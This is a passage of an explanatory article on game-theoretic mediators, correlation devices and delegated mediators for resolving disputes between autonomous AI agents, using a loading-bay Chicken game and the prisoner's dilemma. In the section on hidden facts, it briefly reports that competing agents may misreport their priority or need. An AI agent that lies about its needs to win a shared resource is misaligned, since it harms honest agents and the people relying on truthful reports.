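# Mediators and correlation devices for settling disputes between AI agents

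## Disputes between agents and the devices that could settle them

A third party can sometimes help when two autonomous software agents want the same thing, or when both would gain by cooperating but have no reason to trust each other. It can draw lots, advise each agent privately, or act on behalf of agents that delegate their decisions to it. Game theorists have studied such devices since Robert Aumann's 1974 work, mostly with people, firms and states in mind. The same reasoning applies to programs that steer vans, book slots or bargain over prices for their owners.

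Two delivery agents, each driving a van for a different company, might reach a single loading bay at the same moment. Each wants to unload first but would much rather go second than crash. If their loads are equally urgent, their software is equally good and they see the same scene, any reason for one to drive in or hold back is also a reason for the other. They reach the same answer, so they either collide or both wait. To avoid this, they need some difference between them that both can see, which better reasoning can't provide.

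Language models run into this problem in practice. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested copies of a single model on the Dining Philosophers, Edsger Dijkstra's 1965 puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with five forks, and each needs the forks on both sides of it to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, each holds one fork and nobody can eat, which is a deadlock. When the agents moved simultaneously without exchanging messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, with three other models in between. A program that moved at random deadlocked in 13%, but with 20 to 30 runs per model, the samples are too small to distinguish GPT-5.2 from the random program. Letting the agents move one at a time solved the problem for three of the five models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still stalled in 60% of runs because it chose to wait too often.

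The Gemini agents, which had performed worst, stopped deadlocking altogether when the prompt told agents in even-numbered seats to reach right first and those in odd-numbered seats to reach left first. Three rounds of messages before each move also eliminated deadlock, but a single round left the deadlock rate at 87%. Exchanging messages is less dependable for rival vans, because an agent that gains by bluffing can always announce that it is coming in regardless.

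### Chicken at the loading bay

In game theory, a game specifies the agents in an interaction, the moves each can make, and the payoff each receives for every combination of moves. A payoff is a number that is higher for outcomes the agent likes better. A strategy is an agent's plan for choosing its move. The loading bay dispute fits a game called Chicken, in which each agent either insists (D, from "defect") or yields (C, from "cooperate"). *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) used the following payoffs in an experiment with people. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

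| | Second agent insists (D) | Second agent yields (C) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent insists (D) | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| First agent yields (C) | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in each of which one agent insists and the other yields. The agent that yields gets only 3, but it would get 0 if it insisted too. If both yield, each gets 7, but either could get 9 by insisting, so mutual yielding is not an equilibrium. Of the two equilibria, each agent prefers the one in which it insists, and nothing in the game determines which one they reach.

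A third equilibrium treats the agents alike and uses mixed strategies, in which each agent picks its move at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the other agent insists with probability p. Insisting then gives an average payoff of 9(1 − p), and yielding gives 3p + 7(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 2/5, and if both agents insist with that probability, neither can gain by changing its strategy. Each gets 5.4 on average. One drawback is that the vans collide 16% of the time (the top left corner of the table), because both agents insist with probability 2/5 × 2/5.

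The agents can avoid collisions by following a fair coin that both can see. On heads, the first agent insists and the second yields; on tails, they swap. Each agent's average payoff is (9 + 3)/2 = 6. As Duffy and Feltovich point out, both agents strictly prefer to honour the result even after they have seen it, as long as each expects the other to honour it. The winner gets 9 by insisting but would get 7 by yielding, and the loser gets 3 by yielding but would get 0 by insisting, so no enforcement is needed. Their expected payoffs are equal before the toss, but afterwards the winner gets three times as much as the loser.

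The 7s in the bottom right corner are rather high. They make sense if two vans that both yield can divide the hour between them. If both vans wait and nothing moves, the payoffs there should be closer to 0. With 0s in that corner, the probability of insisting in the mixed equilibrium rises to 3/4 and each agent's average payoff falls to 2.25, while the average with the coin stays at 6.

### Three kinds of dispute

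At the bay, each agent wants to go first, but both would rather go second than crash, so they need a way to settle on an order. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to align their actions, from conflict, where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left someone better off and nobody worse off. They warn that two agents who want the same prize do not share a goal in this sense, because only one can have it. A crash at the bay is therefore conflict by their definition, even though a coin toss is enough to prevent it.

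Disputes are harder to settle in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. Dispatching agents could do the same with the loading bay, each reserving the whole morning to be safe, until neither company can plan its deliveries.

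The usual model of these disputes is the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to get language models to cooperate, uses a version in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though both would get more from mutual cooperation.

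A dispute can also depend on facts that one side hides. Suppose both companies accept that a van with melting cargo should unload first. Only the agent in charge of a van knows what is in it, so either agent could claim to be carrying frozen fish. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, notes that an agent competing for a shared resource can misreport its priority or need. This also hurts honest agents, because one that really is carrying fish cannot prove it by saying so. Under such uncertainty, according to Hammond and colleagues, an agent weighs the gain from a more demanding offer against the risk that the other side refuses, and sometimes the two sides make incompatible demands and lose a deal that both wanted. They add that greater capability may not solve this problem, because it comes from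 the incentives.

Real quarrels mix these elements, and which device helps depends on which of them is doing the damage.

### Four devices, from weakest to strongest

The weakest device is a public coin toss, which is the simplest correlation device. A correlation device sends agents linked random signals before they act. Another example is a traffic light that shows green to one road and red to the other. A coin toss can settle who goes first, but not much else. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's payoff is still 1 higher if it defects, whichever side comes up, and a toss cannot reveal which agent's need is more urgent. A coin toss requires little trust, but the agents must believe that the odds are as announced and that they both see the same toss, and someone must stop the loser from demanding another.

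A recommending mediator draws a joint plan at random and tells each agent only its own part, which the agent may ignore. It can do more than the coin because each agent's instruction is secret. In Chicken, an agent told to yield does not know whether the other was told the same, so the mediator can sometimes get both to yield and receive 7 each. This raises the average payoff slightly above the coin's 6, provided the odds make obeying each agent's best choice. A mediator that collects private reports before making recommendations can also begin to take hidden facts into account.

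A mediator that only makes private recommendations cannot repair a social dilemma in which defection is dominant, meaning that it gives an agent the best outcome whatever the others do. For that reason, Tewolde and colleagues exclude both private recommendations and cheap talk (conversation that binds no one) from their list of cooperation mechanisms. An agent advised to cooperate can treat the advice as a forecast of what its partner will do and defect anyway. A recommending mediator also requires more trust than a coin does, because the agents never see the whole draw. They have to believe that the operator's stated odds are true and that the operator is not passing one side's instructions or secrets to the other.

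A delegated mediator chooses moves for the agents that delegate to it, depending on which others have also delegated. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe it as a reliable entity that asks for the right to play on the agents' behalf and then behaves in a way fixed in advance. It cannot force agents to delegate, and any agent may still play for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a mediator could publish a rule that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for the one that delegates if only one does. An agent that expects the other to delegate then has no incentive to stay out and defect, since it would get 1 against the mediator's defection, compared with 2 if it also delegated.

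Tewolde and colleagues mention a similar, familiar case, the navigation system that chooses the road for all the drivers who let it. Because a delegated mediator can act on messages from the agents, it can also take reports about private facts, with the same risk that the reports are false. Delegating requires much more of an agent than believing in some odds, because the agent gives up its own move and relies on the mediator to follow the published rule and to know correctly who else has delegated.

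An arbitrator's decision binds the parties without their continuing consent because it is enforced, for example by a court, a deposit or a platform that can expel them. An arbitrator can settle disputes over precedence, by putting the vans in a queue, and disputes over broken cooperation, by fining the agent that blocked out the morning. Hidden facts remain a problem, because a ruling based on a false claim is wrong but still binding. The agents have to trust the arbitrator to judge well and the enforcer not to overreach, and they cannot withdraw if either fails.

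*Mediation and Peace*, by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, analyses disputes between states, where an enforcing arbitrator is usually unavailable because the parties are sovereign. It finds that a mediator who can only make unenforceable recommendations can be as effective as an arbitrator. The mediator's recommendations do not reveal to a strong party that its opponent is weak, which gives the strong party reason to accept terms it would otherwise reject. This result applies to a model in which hidden strength is the obstacle to agreement. It does not help with the prisoner's dilemma, where the agents know all the payoffs and still have an incentive to defect.

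### Agents with different owners

When one company owns both machines in a standoff, it can add a rule to their software or send a person to intervene. In December 2025, two driverless Waymo cars touched while turning in a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third could not get past. A person in a yellow vest came to deal with it, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* (Landymore, 2026) describes two sidewalk robots that met face to face in Hollywood and stood there for half a minute before one backed out. Both appear to have belonged to Serve Robotics, though the police scene beside them may have contributed to the halt as much as the encounter did.

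Machines with different owners already share streets. About 100 delivery robots from two rival companies, Coco and Serve, operate in Chicago, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. The AI Incident Database lists a December 2024 collision in Los Angeles between a Waymo robotaxi and a Serve robot. This traffic accident shows that machines with no common owner can get in each other's way, though it is not evidence that the two were bargaining over the crossing.

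Reid and colleagues sort deployments of software agents by how much governance the parties share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may join under agreed rules, or the agents may meet in an open environment with no central authority. Agreed rules can include a dispute-resolution clause, so that a repair does not stall while each owner maintains that its own agent acted correctly. In an open environment, nobody has the standing to set rules for everyone, and Reid and colleagues name this "absence of convening authority" as a risk in itself. They also expect agents there to have partly opposed goals by default. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), on a power-grid application, lists similar recurring causes of conflict, including competition for shared resources, partial information and fragmented authority.

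Few agents operate in the open environment so far. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another, even within a single firm. Some of the groundwork is in place, though. Since January 2026, some Australian bank customers have been able to authorise an AI agent to complete purchases through Mastercard's Agent Pay. The case for settling the matter now rests more on where deployment is heading than on past disputes that went badly.

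Hammond and colleagues doubt that making agents nicer would be enough to replace these devices, since agents that serve their own users faithfully will still clash if the users' interests do. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, adds that we cannot assume every participant in an open ecosystem receives the same moral instruction, or that an instruction to sacrifice payoff will survive pressure to perform. Tewolde also notes that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas. The remaining option is to change the rules of the encounter, usually without any power to compel the agents. For Tennenholtz, one of the major challenges of game theory is to work out how a mediator who cannot enforce behaviour can lead agents.

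Somebody also has to run the device. Reid and colleagues expect that people will build and operate the first shared infrastructure for open environments, and that the organisations whose agents depend on it will not control it. In that case, the two van companies would have to agree on whose coin to accept before either van reached the bay.

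## Theory: recommendations that agents have reason to follow

Suppose the two van companies have agreed on an operator, whose device privately advises each van to insist or to yield. The vans can ignore the advice. The device is useful only if each van, given its own advice, does at least as well by following it as by making any other move, provided the other van follows its advice too. When the device's odds of issuing each pair of recommendations have this property, game theorists call them a correlated equilibrium.

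Aumann introduced the idea in 1974 with an example that *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) retells. Two agents have three moves each, and the best Nash equilibrium of their game gives each a payoff of 4 2/3. A device picks one of the letters A, B and C with equal probability. The first agent learns only whether the letter was A, and the second learns only whether it was C. If each agent plays one move when its letter is picked and another when it is not, each gets 5 on average and neither can gain by changing its plan. A public lottery over the Nash equilibria cannot give both agents more than 4 2/3.

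The operator of a correlation device can replace any signals the device sends with recommended moves and get the same outcomes. An agent that would yield after any of several signals will also yield if told only "yield", because a move that is best in each of those cases is also best on average across them.

### The obedience test

A recommending device amounts to a list of probabilities, one for each joint move. Let p(a, s) be the probability that it recommends move a to a particular agent and moves s to the others, and let u(a, s) be that agent's payoff if everyone obeys. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, states the test as an inequality. For every move a that the agent might hear and every alternative b,

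Σ p(a, s) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ p(a, s) · u(b, s),

where both sums run over everything the others might have heard. The left side measures what the agent gets by playing a when it hears a, and the right side what it would get by playing b instead. The odds are a correlated equilibrium if the inequality holds for every agent.

Duffy and Feltovich apply the test to the Chicken game at the loading bay. The device recommends D (insist) or C (yield) to each agent, with probabilities pDD, pDC, pCD and pCC for the four pairs, where the first letter is the first agent's recommendation. Suppose the first agent hears D. Obeying gives it 0 if the second agent also heard D, and 9 if the second agent heard C. Yielding would give it 3 or 7, respectively. The first agent therefore obeys if 9pDC ≥ 3pDD + 7pDC, which simplifies to 2pDC ≥ 3pDD.

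Now suppose the first agent is told C (yield). Obeying gives it 3 if the second agent insists and 7 if the second agent yields, while insisting would give it 0 or 9 in the same two cases. The first agent obeys if 3pCD + 7pCC ≥ 9pCC, or 3pCD ≥ 2pCC. The second agent's conditions are the same with the roles swapped.

| | Hears D | Hears C |
|---|---|---|
| First agent obeys if | 2pDC ≥ 3pDD | 3pCD ≥ 2pCC |
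| Second agent obeys if | 2pCD ≥ 3pDD | 3pDC ≥ 2pCC |

The device may sometimes send both vans in, or hold both back, but only if it sends in just one van often enough.

### Better and worse devices

Suppose a device draws DC, CD and CC with probability 1/3 each. An agent that hears D knows that the other heard C, because the device never draws DD, so it gets 9 by obeying and would get 7 by playing C. For an agent that hears C, the other is equally likely to have heard D or C. Obeying gives it (3 + 7)/2 = 5 on average, and playing D would give it (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. Both agents therefore obey, and each averages (9 + 3 + 7)/3 = 6 1/3, a little more than the 6 they would get from a public coin.

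The operator can do slightly better by recommending CC more often. Let DC and CD each have probability p, which leaves 1 − 2p for CC. Each agent's average payoff is then 12p + 7(1 − 2p) = 7 − 2p, so the operator should choose the smallest p at which the agents still have reason to obey. An agent that hears C has reason to obey if 3p ≥ 2(1 − 2p), or p ≥ 2/7. At p = 2/7 the device draws CC with probability 3/7 and each agent averages 6 3/7, the highest payoff that any correlated equilibrium of this game gives to both.

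That last improvement is fragile. At p = 2/7, an agent that hears C expects 5.4 whether it obeys or insists, so any suspicion that the other van might yield when advised to insist would lead it to disobey. With probabilities of 1/3 each, the agent expects to lose half a point by disobeying. A cautious operator would probably give up the extra tenth of a point for that safety margin.

Some devices leave both agents worse off than they would be without one. If DD has probability 1/4 and DC and CD have 3/8 each, every condition in the table still holds, so neither van can gain by disobeying alone. An agent that hears C knows that the other heard D, and yields. An agent that hears D faces an insisting opponent with probability 2/5, and again expects 5.4 from either move. The vans crash a quarter of the time and each averages 4.5, the lowest payoff that a correlated equilibrium can give both.

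| Device | DD | DC | CD | CC | Average payoff to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both | 0 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 6 3/7 |
| Equal thirds | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6 1/3 |
| Public coin | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 6 |
| No device, mixed equilibrium | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 5.4 |
| Worst for both | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 | 4.5 |

Even the best device raises the coin's payoff by only 7%. It beats the coin only because two yielding vans get 14 between them, while a winner and a loser get 12. If both vans wait and the bay stands empty, recommending CC is a waste and the operator can do no better than the coin. Forges and Ray give the general condition for Chicken, which is that the payoff from mutual yielding must exceed the average of the winner's and the loser's payoffs.

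### Why the advice must stay private

With equal thirds, an agent that hears C obeys because the other van may be coming in. If the operator announced both recommendations, then after a draw of CC each agent would know that the other was about to yield, and would insist to get 9 instead of 7. When both agents see the whole draw, they will follow it only if neither can gain by changing only its own move, so every outcome the device recommends must be a Nash equilibrium. A public draw can therefore only mix Nash equilibria, and in this game such mixtures never give both agents more than 6.

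A leak to one side does a different kind of damage. Suppose the operator secretly shows the first agent both recommendations. The first agent still obeys after DC and CD, but after CC it insists and gets 9. Its average rises from 6 1/3 to 7, and the second agent's falls to 5. The second agent can't do anything about this, even if it finds out. When it hears C, it now knows that the first van will come in, so it gets 3 if it yields and 0 if it insists. The corrupted device therefore still passes the obedience test, and an operator can sell one side's advice to the other without giving the victim a reason to disobey.

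### Moves that no device can recommend

The inequality also shows why private recommendations fail in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a is a strictly dominated move, so that some other move b gives a higher payoff against every s. The right side then exceeds the left if p(a, s) is above zero for any s, so the device can satisfy the inequality only by never recommending a.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use, an agent has reason to follow advice to cooperate only if 2pCC ≥ 3pCC + pCD, where pCC is the probability that both agents are advised to cooperate and pCD is the probability that only this agent is. This is possible only if both probabilities are zero, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. Aumann's version of the dilemma pays each agent 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one agent defects, it gets 6 and the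 other gets 0. Flipping a coin to decide who defects would give each agent 3 on average, more than mutual cooperation does, but the agent assigned to cooperate would defect instead.

The restriction rules out more than dominated moves. Forges and Ray list several kinds of game in which recommendations add nothing to the Nash equilibria. In a two-agent zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, no device can raise both agents' payoffs. In a standard model where firms choose how much to produce, with linear demand and constant costs, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium.

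An operator can sometimes get around the limit by sending a signal after play has begun. Forges and Ray give an example, due to Roger Myerson, in which the first agent either stays out, which gives both agents 3, or enters. After entry, the two choose moves at the same time. If their moves match, one agent gets 7 and the other gets 2, depending on which moves they chose. Otherwise both get nothing. Planning to enter and accept 2 is dominated, because staying out gives the first agent 3. A mediator that hands out complete plans before the start can therefore never recommend that plan, and the second agent can never average more than 3. If the operator instead waits until the first agent has entered and then tosses a public coin to choose between the two matching outcomes, each agent expects 4.5. The first agent is then willing to enter, and it will follow the coin even when assigned 2, because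 failing to match would leave it with nothing.

### An obedient agent may still get a bad deal

Even when a device passes the test, the agents may ignore it. If the second agent disregards the advice and always insists, the first does best to yield, whatever the device recommends. Duffy and Feltovich note that all three Nash equilibria of Chicken remain equilibria when the device is added. Passing the test therefore means only that following the advice is stable once each agent expects the other to follow it. Laboratory experiments with people have tested where that expectation comes from.

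Obedience also does not show that the terms are fair. A device that always recommends DC meets all four conditions, but it gives the first agent 9 every time and the second agent 3. The second agent obeys because the alternative is a crash. It could secure 3 without any device by always yielding, so the device gives it no more than the minimum it would accept from anyone. A coin weighted 90% in the first agent's favour also meets the conditions, with average payoffs of 8.4 and 3.6.

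Every point in the region of payoffs between these extremes passes the obedience test, so the operator has to choose one. Agents that expect each other to comply will comply whichever point the operator picks. High compliance is therefore very weak evidence that customers are content.

### Where the shared odds come from

So far both agents have known the device's odds and agreed on them. In 1987 Aumann made the bolder claim that rational agents will play a correlated equilibrium even without a device.

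The argument starts from a list of all possible states of the world, each specifying everything that matters, including what every agent does. An agent doesn't know which state is the true one, but its information rules some out. Aumann assumes that all agents began with the same probabilities over the states, and that each agent, whatever it has learned, picks the move with the highest expected payoff. The moves, as an outside observer would see them, are then distributed as a correlated equilibrium. The proof treats the true state as the draw and each agent's choice as its recommendation. Since that choice was best given each piece of information that could have led to it, the obedience inequality holds.

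The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the agents began with the same probabilities, which economists call the common prior assumption. Aumann defends it by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, disagreed, and Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, sets out the dispute. Gul saw two ways to read Aumann's model. On the first, the shared prior could describe beliefs that the agents really held at some earlier time. But nothing in Bayesian reasoning requires different agents to start with the same beliefs, and each agent would also need to have held beliefs about its own future choice. On the second, there was no earlier time, and the model describes only what each agent now believes about the others,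 about their beliefs, and so on. The prior is then just a way of representing those beliefs, and it makes no sense to assume that the agents share it. Gul concluded that neither reading supports the claim that equilibrium follows unavoidably from the Bayesian view.

Aumann replied in 1998 that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, as many situations in axiomatic arguments are. A common prior follows if agents with the same information always assign the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence). Hédoin objects that the first condition practically restates the common prior assumption, and that seems right. Aumann's reply shows that the assumption is coherent, but gives someone who doubts it no new reason to accept it.

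Others have tried to repair the common prior assumption. In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) characterise two local versions of it for situations with no earlier stage. In *Common priors under endogenous uncertainty*, Guarino and Tsakas (2021) address a related problem, that a common prior can make an agent's beliefs about the others depend on the agent's own choice of strategy. Eddie Dekel and Marciano Siniscalchi had proposed ruling such priors out. Guarino and Tsakas prove that this restriction is equivalent to a condition on which bets the agents would accept, which at least ties it to something observable.

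Much of this dispute doesn't apply when the operator publishes the odds. Duffy and Feltovich use this solution, which goes back to Myerson, by having a neutral third party announce the probabilities before drawing. Gul's objection is to the idea that correlated play arises by itself among rational strangers, so it doesn't apply to a device with posted odds as long as the agents believe those odds.

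If agents disagree about a correlation device's odds, the theory guarantees very little about the outcome. Aumann gives the example of a zero-sum game in which sensible play yields +1 for one agent and −1 for the other. If the two disagree about the odds, both can obey the device while each expects to win 3, even though one agent's winnings must come from the other. A public coin is less sensitive to such disagreement. Once both agents have seen it land, each does best to honour the result whatever it thinks of the odds. A hidden bias would make the coin unfair but wouldn't give either agent a reason to disobey. With private recommendations, whether an agent does best to obey depends on what it believes the odds are.

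### Committing before the draw

Some agents can bind themselves before they hear anything. Suppose each must choose either to commit to the device, and so carry out whatever it recommends, or to stay out and pick a move of its own. If committing is best for each agent when the others commit, the odds form a coarse correlated equilibrium. In symbols, for every agent and every fixed move b,

Σ p(a, s) · u(a, s) ≥ Σ p(a, s) · u(b, s),

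where the sums now run over the agent's own recommendation a as well as over s. The agent makes one comparison, between accepting the device wholesale and playing b throughout, and can't wait to see whether it likes its recommendation. Any correlated equilibrium passes this weaker test, since adding up an agent's obedience conditions for a given b yields the condition above.

Forges and Ray illustrate the difference with a game from Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial. Each agent has three moves, and the payoffs are as follows.

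| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Centre | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium is top and left, which gives each agent 3. Suppose instead that a device draws one of the three cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, with equal odds. An agent that commits to following the draw averages (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4. If the first agent stays out while the second commits, its best fixed moves, top and centre, each average only 8/3, so it does better by committing. Without commitment the scheme fails, because when the first agent hears "bottom" it knows that the second will play right, and it would switch to top to get 4 instead of 2.

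This kind of commitment doesn't help at the loading bay or in the prisoner's dilemma, because the two kinds of equilibrium coincide when every agent has only two moves. It can help in games with more moves. Forges and Ray cite work on duopolies and public goods in which ordinary recommendations offer nothing beyond Nash equilibrium but commitment brings substantial gains. Something outside the game, such as a contract or locked software, then has to stop the agents from backing out once they have heard their recommendations.

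### Computing a device

For two vans with two moves each, the operator can work out the probabilities of the joint moves by hand. With more agents, it can use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. The operator chooses the probabilities that maximise, for example, the agents' total payoff, with the obedience conditions as the inequalities. A computer can solve such programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. There is no such straightforward method for finding Nash equilibria, because they require the agents to randomise independently, which is not a linear condition.

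The linear program can become very large. Twenty vans with two moves each face only 40 obedience conditions, but they have 1,048,576 joint moves, and every further van doubles that number. Listing the payoffs would take just as long as writing down the program. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden pointed out in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2008) that the linear program is fast only relative to the size of this input. They looked instead at games with a short description, such as congestion games, in which each agent picks a set of roads and the delay on a road depends only on how many agents use it.

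Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm uses a linear program's dual, a companion program in which variables and constraints trade places. Here the dual has few variables and a vast number of constraints, and it is set up to have no solution because a correlated equilibrium always exists. The algorithm searches it for a solution anyway, using the ellipsoid method, which repeatedly proposes a candidate, finds constraints that the candidate violates, and shrinks the region left to search. To find the violation, the algorithm computes a separate randomisation for each agent from the long-run behaviour of a Markov chain, a process that switches between moves with fixed probabilities.

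The search necessarily fails after a manageable number of steps, leaving a short list of randomisations. Some weighted mixture of these is a correlated equilibrium, and a second, much smaller linear program finds the weights. To run the device, the operator draws one entry from the list using these weights, then draws each agent's move independently as that entry prescribes. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, report that other researchers found cases in which the original algorithm misses an exact equilibrium, and they supply a variant that always finds one.

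The correlated equilibrium this procedure finds may have a low total payoff. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in most of the games they study, including congestion games. A fast algorithm for it would therefore also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. They can optimise efficiently in some cases, such as games where an agent cares how many others chose each move but not which ones did. A routing service can therefore promise drivers advice that they have reason to follow, but it should be more careful about promising the best such advice.

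### Learning to correlate without a device

Agents that meet repeatedly may not need an operator. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that a simple rule called regret matching leads to correlated play. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra had earlier shown a similar result for another kind of learning.

Suppose the two vans have met ten times, and the first yielded in six of those rounds. The other van insisted in two of the six and yielded in the other four, so the first van earned 2 × 3 + 4 × 7 = 34. If the first van had insisted in all six and the other van had behaved the same, it would have earned 4 × 9 = 36. Its regret for having yielded rather than insisted is the 2 points it missed, averaged over all ten rounds, or 0.2 per round.

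If the van yielded in the latest round, it now switches to insisting with a probability equal to that regret divided by a fixed number, which is large enough to keep the probability of switching well below one. With 20 as the divisor, the probability is 0.2/20, or 1%. If the regret were zero or negative, the van would keep yielding. An agent with more than two moves does the same calculation for each alternative to its latest move. After every round the agents update their totals and repeat the procedure.

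A regret of this kind is the amount by which an obedience condition fails. In the ten rounds above, the outcome CD had a frequency of 0.2 and CC a frequency of 0.4. With these frequencies as the probabilities, the condition 3pCD ≥ 2pCC becomes 0.6 ≥ 0.8, which fails by 0.2, the van's regret. Regret matching drives all such regrets towards zero in the long run. Once no regret remains, the frequencies of the joint moves satisfy every obedience condition, so they form a correlated equilibrium.

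The agents randomise separately in each round, but their moves end up correlated because they share a history. Suppose the first van insists and the second yields for 500 rounds, and then they swap roles for another 500. A tally of the outcomes would show DC half the time and CD half the time, as if the vans had been tossing a public coin. Each van needs only its own payoffs and a record of what both vans did, so it doesn't have to know the other's payoffs.

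This result guarantees only that the frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria, which includes bad and lopsided ones. If the vans fall into a pattern where the first always insists and the second always yields, neither has any regret, so the pattern never changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners of this kind end up defecting, because mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. Fang, Deshwal and Yu (2025), in *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium*, raise the same concern about efficiency and propose a coordinator that learns which recommendations to issue by asking agents how much they would save by deviating. Regret matching is also slow. According to Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, the number of rounds it needs grows faster than in proportion to the precision required, while each extra digit of precision adds only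 modestly to the work of their own algorithm. Regret matching also can't help two vans that meet only once, because they have no history to learn from.

### Agents that plan many moves ahead

A real dispatching agent makes a series of decisions and observes things along the way. If it faces 30 yes-or-no decisions in a morning, it has more than a billion complete plans, too many to keep a separate regret for every pair. Theorists therefore work with swap regret, which is the most an agent could have gained by applying a fixed replacement rule to its whole record, such as "wherever I used plan 7, use plan 12 instead". If every agent's average swap regret goes to zero, joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium.

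For years nobody knew how to reduce swap regret efficiently when the number of plans is this large. Two teams (Dagan and colleagues; Peng and Rubinstein) found methods, which they circulated in 2023 and published in 2024. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, call these results a breakthrough but explain that the methods are slow. After T rounds the average regret has fallen only to about 1/log T, so the number of rounds needed for a regret of ε grows exponentially in 1/ε. Halving the error means roughly squaring the number of rounds, which makes the methods practical only for rough approximations.

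Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that no learning method can do much better in general. To get swap regret very low, any algorithm needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the dimension of the agent's strategy space. They also show that, for a broad class of games, finding an approximate correlated equilibrium on a list of limited length is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even by methods other than learning. The problem is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method of finding it. Correlated equilibria are therefore the easy ones to compute, as textbooks say, only when the agents have few enough plans to list.

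Their hardness proof did not settle the case of sequential games written out as a tree of decisions. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) addressed that case in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, deriving their results with the help of the language model GPT-6.2 Astra. They show that finding an exact correlated equilibrium in these games is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm extracts a short list of joint plans from a very accurate approximate Nash equilibrium, then uses a linear program to adjust the probabilities until every obedience condition holds exactly. The problem is also PPAD-complete if the list must stay within certain length limits, but a fast algorithm might still exist without them.

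Finding a good equilibrium in these games is intractable in the worst case. Cheval and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Horn that deciding whether any correlated equilibrium exceeds a given total payoff is EXPTIME-hard, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm.

These results all concern a mediator that gives each agent its complete plan before play begins. An operator can instead reveal each recommended move only when the agent reaches that decision. Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges defined an equilibrium for this arrangement in 2008, and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. An agent that receives its advice one move at a time has fewer ways to exploit it than an agent that has seen the whole plan, so the operator has fewer deviations to deter.

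## Theory: mediators that act for the agents who delegate

A delegated mediator can bring about cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where private recommendations fail, because an agent must hand over its move to get the mediator's help and can then no longer defect.

### A contract that depends on who signs

Monderer and Tennenholtz's model starts from an ordinary game and lets each agent send the mediator a message from a fixed list instead of making a move. Sending a message gives the mediator the right to move for that agent. The mediator commits in advance to a joint strategy for every possible set S of delegating agents and every combination of their messages. This strategy can be random, and it can correlate the members' moves. Agents outside S move for themselves, and each combination of moves gives the same payoffs as in the original game.

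A minimal mediator accepts only one message, meaning "play for me". Its rule is a list with one joint strategy for each set of agents that might delegate. With two agents, the list has three entries: both delegate, only the first does, or only the second does. With ten agents it has 1,023 entries, though the single rule "cooperate if all ten delegate, otherwise defect" specifies them all.

In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues call it a mediated equilibrium when delegating is a best response for every agent. Such equilibria can produce better outcomes than recommendations can, but not every outcome that a central authority could impose.

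### The prisoner's dilemma with a mediator

The mediator described earlier, which cooperates for both agents if both delegate and defects for a lone delegator, gives each agent a third option.

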